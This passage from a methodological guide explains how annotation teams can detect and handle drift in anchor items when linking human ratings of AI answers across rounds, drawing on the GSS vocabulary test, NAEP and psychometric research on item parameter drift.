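A cheaper version has each rater judge 20 anchors under one set of instructions and 20 under the other, in random order. Because this compares raters with themselves, the standard error with 100 raters drops to about 1.4 points if everyone reacts to the instructions in the same way. But raters who see the new instructions first can't forget them when they switch to the old ones. The team should check that the result holds using only the judgments each rater made under the first instructions they read, even though that comparison is much noisier.

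If the instructions and the interface changed together, the team can test all four combinations of old and new, with one group of raters for each. This shows the effect of each change and whether the two together do more than either alone. Epping and colleagues used this design to test two mixes of feedback items and two ways of answering, while the images that needed labels stayed the same for everyone. The team can test a new reward system the same way by keeping some raters on the old pay.

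The rerun has to copy the old round closely. If the spring raters also saw a training video and six worked examples, the old-instructions group needs them too. The team should save these materials and a working copy of the interface before it changes anything. NAEP had to wait two years for such a comparison after its 1986 reading anomaly. An annotation team can avoid the delay by keeping about a tenth of its raters on the old instructions from the day it introduces the new ones.

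## Anchors that age and how to replace them

Rerunning the old instructions won't reproduce the old judgments if the anchors have aged. An anchor ages when its text stays the same but judgments of it start to reflect something else, such as whether raters know a word that has fallen out of use. Psychometricians treat this as a form of item parameter drift, any change over time in an item's statistical properties. In a dissertation on repeated test questions, Xin Li credits the idea to a 1983 paper by the statistician Harvey Goldstein.

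Goldstein's *Measuring educational standards* (2004) describes a reading test that researchers gave repeatedly between the late 1940s and the early 1960s. Scores seemed to fall, but Start and Wells argued in 1972 that changes in the curriculum and everyday language had made the test harder, so the results did not prove a decline in reading. Goldstein finds it reasonable to assume that background conditions are constant over a very short period. Over longer periods, he writes, the assumption is a matter of judgement on which people may disagree.

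### How an unchanged item ages

Words can become dated within a few years. *How adults’ experience with words changes over time* reports that 35 words, including "eulogize" and "telethon", became less familiar to adults over five years, while ten, including "blockchain" and "glamping", became more familiar. Rehiring the same raters doesn't prevent this. *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* traces the meanings of words in speeches and finds that speakers of all ages quickly adopt new uses. Most people who often used "outstanding" to mean "still remaining" did so less and less over the years.

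An anchor's agreed key can also become wrong when the facts change. An answer that names the current head of government is right only until someone else takes office. Answers that mention prices, laws or products can go out of date in the same way.

Old AI answers also age because newer ones are better. On Arena, voters rejected the same frozen models more and more often as other models improved. Later raters may find both answers in a pair from an early chatbot so poor that they barely care which is better, and their votes then move towards a 50–50 split. The old style may also reveal that the pair is an anchor.

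Even anchors that have not aged can become unrepresentative of the target items. Goldstein points out that linking assumes a constant relationship between the repeated questions and the rest of the test, although the rest changes over time. If users move from asking for recipes to asking AI to plan a week of meals and order the food, raters' strictness about recipes may no longer predict their strictness about the target items.

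### Raters who recognise the anchors

Examiners have long worried about candidates knowing the questions in advance. Goldstein describes the usual practice of repeating perhaps 15% of a test, few enough questions to avoid "detection" but enough to link the scores. Once a board publishes a question, teachers can use it to prepare later pupils, and Bramley and Black (2008), in *Maintaining performance standards*, note that examiners can then no longer expect its difficulty to stay the same.

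Crowd workers have similar opportunities. Many clients mix control questions with known answers into their tasks and tend to reuse a small set, because good ones take effort to write. Someone who does thousands of tasks for one client can learn to identify these questions, and workers swap tips on forums. There is little documentation of how often paid annotators recognise repeated items, but some task designs make them easy to spot.

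Suppose each of 100 raters judges 80 target pairs and 20 of the 40 anchors, and two raters judge each target pair. Two raters who compare notes will have about ten anchors in common and, on average, less than one target pair, so nearly every pair they share is an anchor. A team can disguise this by giving everyone the same few dozen throwaway pairs, with new ones each round. That doesn't help with returning raters, since any pair they recognize from an earlier round must be an anchor.

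Raters who recognize a keyed anchor look more careful than they are. Recognition can also hide drift on preference anchors, because people may repeat the choice they remember making. If 30% of the autumn judgments simply repeat the spring ones and the rest fall by eight points, the measured fall will be only 5.6 points. One warning sign is that returning raters judge anchors much faster than target pairs of the same length, while new raters do not.

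### Fifty years of the same ten words

The General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults, has included the same ten-word vocabulary test since 1974. For each word, people choose the closest in meaning from five options. The GSS keeps the words secret (researchers call them Word A to Word J), so coaching is unlikely to explain any change in the scores.

The General Social Survey's *wordsum7* table counts correct answers to seven of the ten words, and the unweighted average stayed between 3.9 and 4.3 in every survey from 1974 to 2018. But Americans were spending more years in school over that period, which should have raised the average. Twenge, Campbell and Sherman (2019) found that scores fell among people with the same level of education (*Declines in vocabulary among American adults within levels of educational attainment, 1974–2016*).

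Vocabulary scores could have declined among people with the same education because they knew fewer words than before or because the words on the test had dropped out of use. Dorius, Alwin and Pacheco (2016), in *Twentieth Century Intercohort Trends in Verbal Ability in the United States*, tested both explanations on 22,684 people in 20 surveys. They first checked whether the test worked the same way for people born in different periods. Requiring equal loadings and thresholds lowered the comparative fit index from 0.986 to 0.977. This drop of 0.009 is just within the usual limit of 0.01 but well outside the stricter limit of 0.002. They concluded that changes in the test's measurement properties had not caused the decline.

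Then they measured how often the test's 60 words (the ten tested words and their answer options) appeared in books published during each person's first 15 years. Differences in this exposure accounted for nearly all the differences between generations born after 1945. The effect came from the four harder words, and the estimate for the six easier ones was close to zero.

The two results are compatible because invariance tests cannot detect a loss of familiarity that affects all the words. Annotation anchors written in the same year could likewise age in the same way and pass every test for drift.

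The explanation is still disputed. *Describing and explaining age, period, and cohort trends in Americans’ vocabulary knowledge* (2023) applied a different statistical model to surveys from 1978 to 2018 and found no sign that obsolete words affected the trends. It attributes the flat average to rising education and declining reading, which seemed to cancel out. Twenge and colleagues see mainly a change over time that affected everyone, whereas exposure to words in childhood should produce differences between generations. The dispute is hard to settle with only ten words, all based on vocabulary items from the 1940s.

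A 2015 paper claimed that intelligence was declining in France for biological reasons, based on an intelligence test with norms from 1999. *No negative Flynn effect in France* (Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon, 2021) showed that scores had fallen only on the parts of the test that depend on cultural knowledge, where about a quarter of the questions had become harder for people of equal ability. Scores held steady on the other parts, which had not aged, and this made the cause much clearer. This is a good reason to mix anchors that should age at different speeds, such as arithmetic, everyday advice and topical questions.

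### When the opinion has moved

An anchor on a moral question can move because people changed their minds. From 1988 to 2022, the share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.8% to 67.5%. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, reports a rise of 1.67 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 0.34 for 504 attitudes in the General Social Survey. The question moved by 2.7 in log-odds, and the American medical boards mentioned earlier stop relying on a question's old difficulty after a movement of 0.6. An analyst who applied their rule to a scale of social attitudes would have discarded one of the fastest changes of opinion the survey has recorded.

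The same series also had a wording error. From 2006 to 2018 the GSS accidentally left out the word "should" and asked whether same-sex couples "have the right to marry". Some people may have answered that as a question about the law, especially after the Supreme Court established the right in 2015. The mixed series through 2018 rose by 1.88 points a year, so most of the rise remains after the correction. The survey's staff discovered the missing word only in 2020. An annotation team can catch such errors by using software to compare every anchor's text with the saved original before each round.

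Drift in school tests can be informative in the same way. Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, followed questions from an American physics test over ten years. Some questions became relatively harder and others easier, depending on their content, and these shifts reflected changes in what schools emphasised. Deleting those questions would have removed evidence of a real change in what pupils learned.

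"Dropping" an anchor can mean leaving it out of the link or no longer asking it. A team that tracks opinion should leave an anchor out of the link once opinion on it has moved, but keep asking it and report the change as a finding. A team that only wants to compare models by an unchanging standard may prefer to keep the anchor in the link if the target items cover similar topics.

### Deciding about one anchor

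Clauser (2015) observes that methods for measuring drift give no objective criterion for excluding a question, so practitioners rely on professional judgement or on rules that compare each question with the others. Better judgement depends on several kinds of evidence, some of which a team must collect before the anchor drifts.

The first is a written record of why the team chose each anchor and what would make it obsolete. *The Psychometric Properties of the GSS Wordsum Vocabulary Test* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Haertel, 2007) found no record of why the test's ten words were chosen. An annotation team can add a line such as "retire if the app closes" to its notes on how stable it expects each anchor to be.

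Expert reviewers can then look for dated words, facts and references. They should see the moved and stable anchors mixed together and unlabelled, because people who know that an item has moved can nearly always think of a reason. If they mark the moved anchors as dated no more often than the stable ones, ageing is a weaker explanation.

Interviews with raters can also help. In a made-up example, an anchor asks whether a 14-year-old should have a smartphone, and the share of raters choosing the cautious reply falls from 62% to 44%. Raters might explain that nobody uses the messaging app in the reply any more, which suggests the anchor has aged, or that 14 now seems old enough, which suggests a change of opinion. But these explanations can be inconclusive, as they were in the vignette study of patients.

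The most direct check is to update the dated reference and give the old and new versions to random halves of the raters. If the share is 44% on the old version and 60% on the new one, the reference probably caused most of the fall. If both are near 44%, it probably didn't. Detecting a 15-point gap reliably takes about 175 raters per version.

Finally, the team should calculate its results with and without the disputed anchors. The smartphone pair fell by 0.73 in log-odds, but it is one of 40 anchor pairs, so it changes their average by only 0.02. Eight pairs on the same theme would change it by 0.15 if each fell as much, and then the team should publish both versions.

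| What the team finds | In the link | In later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The text refers to something that no longer exists | Leave it out | Retire it |
| Raters describe a change of opinion | Leave it out when tracking opinion, keep it when only comparing models | Keep asking it and report its movement |
| Returning raters recognise it | Leave it out, or use only new raters' judgments | Replace it from a reserve |
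| The evidence is unclear | Report results with and without it | Ask it for at least one more round |

### Replacing anchors while the series continues

A new anchor has no ratings from earlier rounds, so the team needs at least one round in which raters judge old and new anchors together. The team can then use the old anchors to compare that round with earlier ones and set starting values for the new anchors.

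In 2008, the GSS tested four new vocabulary words alongside its old ten. *An Analysis of the New Vocabulary Items* (Smith, 2009) reports that half of the people being reinterviewed after two years got the new words straight after the old ones. Between 50% and 61% answered each new word correctly, which filled a gap between the easy and hard old words. People being reinterviewed averaged 58.6% on the old words, compared with 56.9% for a fresh sample, so the new words would probably have been slightly harder for the fresh sample too.

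The General Social Survey now has an experimental version of the test that shares seven words with the original. Its *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026) list separate scores for the original, the new version and the seven shared words, so researchers can keep tracking scores on those words without assuming that the two versions are equally hard.

Annotation projects can rotate anchors in a similar way. In the following plan, each group has ten pairs. Every round after the first uses the core, one group from the previous round and one new group.

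| Round | Permanent core | Rotating groups | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judged | A | Judged, then put away |
| 2 | Judged | A and B | Not used |
| 3 | Judged | B and C | Not used |
| 4 | Judged | C and D | Not used |
| 5 | Judged | D and E | Judged again |

Any two neighbouring rounds share 20 pairs. A new group is first used for linking in its second round, in line with the advice researchers gave NAEP after its reading anomaly. Raters judge 30 pairs in most rounds and 40 when the reserve returns.

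Comparing the core with the reserve helps separate the effects of repeated use from those of time. By round 5, the core pairs have been used four times and the reserve pairs only once, although both are equally old. If the core has moved and the reserve hasn't, raters have probably learned to recognise the core. If both have moved by the same amount, recognition is not the main cause, but dated texts, a change of values or stricter raters could still explain the movement.

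The permanent core allows a direct comparison with the first round, but the team has to keep testing it for drift. TIMSS, an international study of pupils' mathematics and science, treats its repeated questions as unchanged. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* (Park, Lee and Xing, 2016) examined 21 of them from 1999, 2003 and 2007 and found drift.

Retiring every anchor that a drift test flags would discard good ones. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* simulated a testing programme in which no question drifted. The test should have flagged about 5% of the repeated questions by chance, but the share it flagged grew with the number of people in each cycle. Even at 5%, a project that began with 40 stable anchors and retired every flagged one would have about 24 left after ten rounds.

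According to *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, a question whose difficulty shifts moderately in the same direction in two successive pools stays in use, with its difficulty updated to the average of the two estimates. Only a large shift leads to immediate removal. For annotation, the two-round rule is useful for moderate shifts, but a large shift on a moral question needs an explanation before the question is removed.

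### What a chain of links costs

If a project always links each round to the one before, the uncertainty builds up. With 20 shared anchors whose shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, each link has an error of 0.067. If the errors are independent, $k$ links in a row have an error of

$$0.067\sqrt{k}$$

Five links therefore give 0.15. The table also shows the smallest general shift the project would detect four times out of five, ignoring uncertainty from the choice of raters.

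| Links in the chain | Linking error (logits) | Smallest detectable shift (logits) | The same shift on an evenly split pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.19 | 5 points |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.27 | 7 points |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.42 | 10 points |
| 10 | 0.212 | 0.59 | 14 points |

Link errors are independent if every link uses different anchors. If the same 20 anchors serve all five links, the error in comparing rounds 1 and 6 depends on how the anchors change. If each anchor varies around a stable value, a reading that is too high in round 3 raises one link and lowers the next, so these errors cancel and the remaining error is only about 0.067. If each anchor drifts further from its starting point every round, the errors don't cancel and the total is 0.15 again.

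The core's usefulness also depends on whether its pairs fluctuate around fixed values or their shifts accumulate from round to round. If ten core pairs fluctuate, they link rounds 1 and 6 directly with an error of 0.095 logits, less than the chain's. If their shifts accumulate, the error is 0.21, more than the chain's. A team can tell which is happening by comparing the spread of the pairs' shifts over one round with the spread over five. The spread stays near 0.3 logits if the pairs fluctuate and grows to about 0.67 if their shifts accumulate.

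Ageing that affects all the anchors is especially damaging because the errors add up from round to round. Suppose old AI answers lose 0.03 logits of approval every round because newer answers make them look worse. Each link would then add 0.03 logits of false severity, or 0.15 after five rounds and 0.30 after ten. Rotating the anchors doesn't prevent this, because every link still compares ratings of the same texts one round apart.

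Using fewer links helps with both problems. Jewsbury and colleagues link each quarter of the Duolingo English Test directly to one reference quarter, so comparing any two quarters takes at most two links. They also calibrate each quarter separately instead of starting from the previous quarter's values, because separate calibration only requires the anchors to stay stable as a group, while carrying values forward assumes that every question stays the same. An annotation project can also use a reference round, as long as every later round shares enough anchors with it.

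### Declaring a break in the series

A team should end one series and start another if it changed the instructions or interface without an overlap, if too few trustworthy anchors remain, if the results with and without the disputed anchors show changes in opposite directions, or if the chain of links has become too uncertain for its purpose. For example, a project that needs to detect a change of about five points on an evenly split pair can tolerate only one link with an error of 0.067.

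The General Social Survey (GSS) faced this choice when the pandemic forced it to replace most face-to-face interviews with a web questionnaire in 2021. It has offered both since 2022. The average on the seven shared vocabulary words, which had never exceeded 4.3, was about 4.5 in 2022 and 2024. People answering online can look words up, and the kind of people who take part may have changed, so the higher average may not mean that Americans know more words. According to the GSS, only experiments on individual questions can separate the effects of the new format from real social change.

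The General Social Survey recommends a standard warning for anyone who reports results from 2021 onwards. Under the policy in its *What's New in 2024*, the survey adds the years to the name of any series it stops maintaining, so one that ran from 1972 to 2022 ends in "7222". It also split the marriage question into two series, one for each wording. Annotation projects could do the same, giving the new series a new name and noting on the chart where the old one ends.

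A team that later needs to link old and new rounds can ask judges to compare answers from both directly. Bramley and Black describe a version for exam scripts in which experts rank packs of ten, five from each year. Ranking ten scripts yields 45 paired comparisons and takes far less time than making them one by one. As with the paired method, the result reflects the judges' current values.

Comparisons between groups within a round also remain usable after a break in the series. Goldstein thinks changes in the gaps between groups are more useful to study than absolute changes over time. If younger raters approve of blunt answers 12 points more often than older raters in the old series and 20 points more often in the new one, a general change in severity would explain little of the difference by itself. A change in the instrument still might, since a new interface could suit one age group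 better, just as a switch from essays to multiple-choice questions may have changed the gap between boys and girls in examinations.
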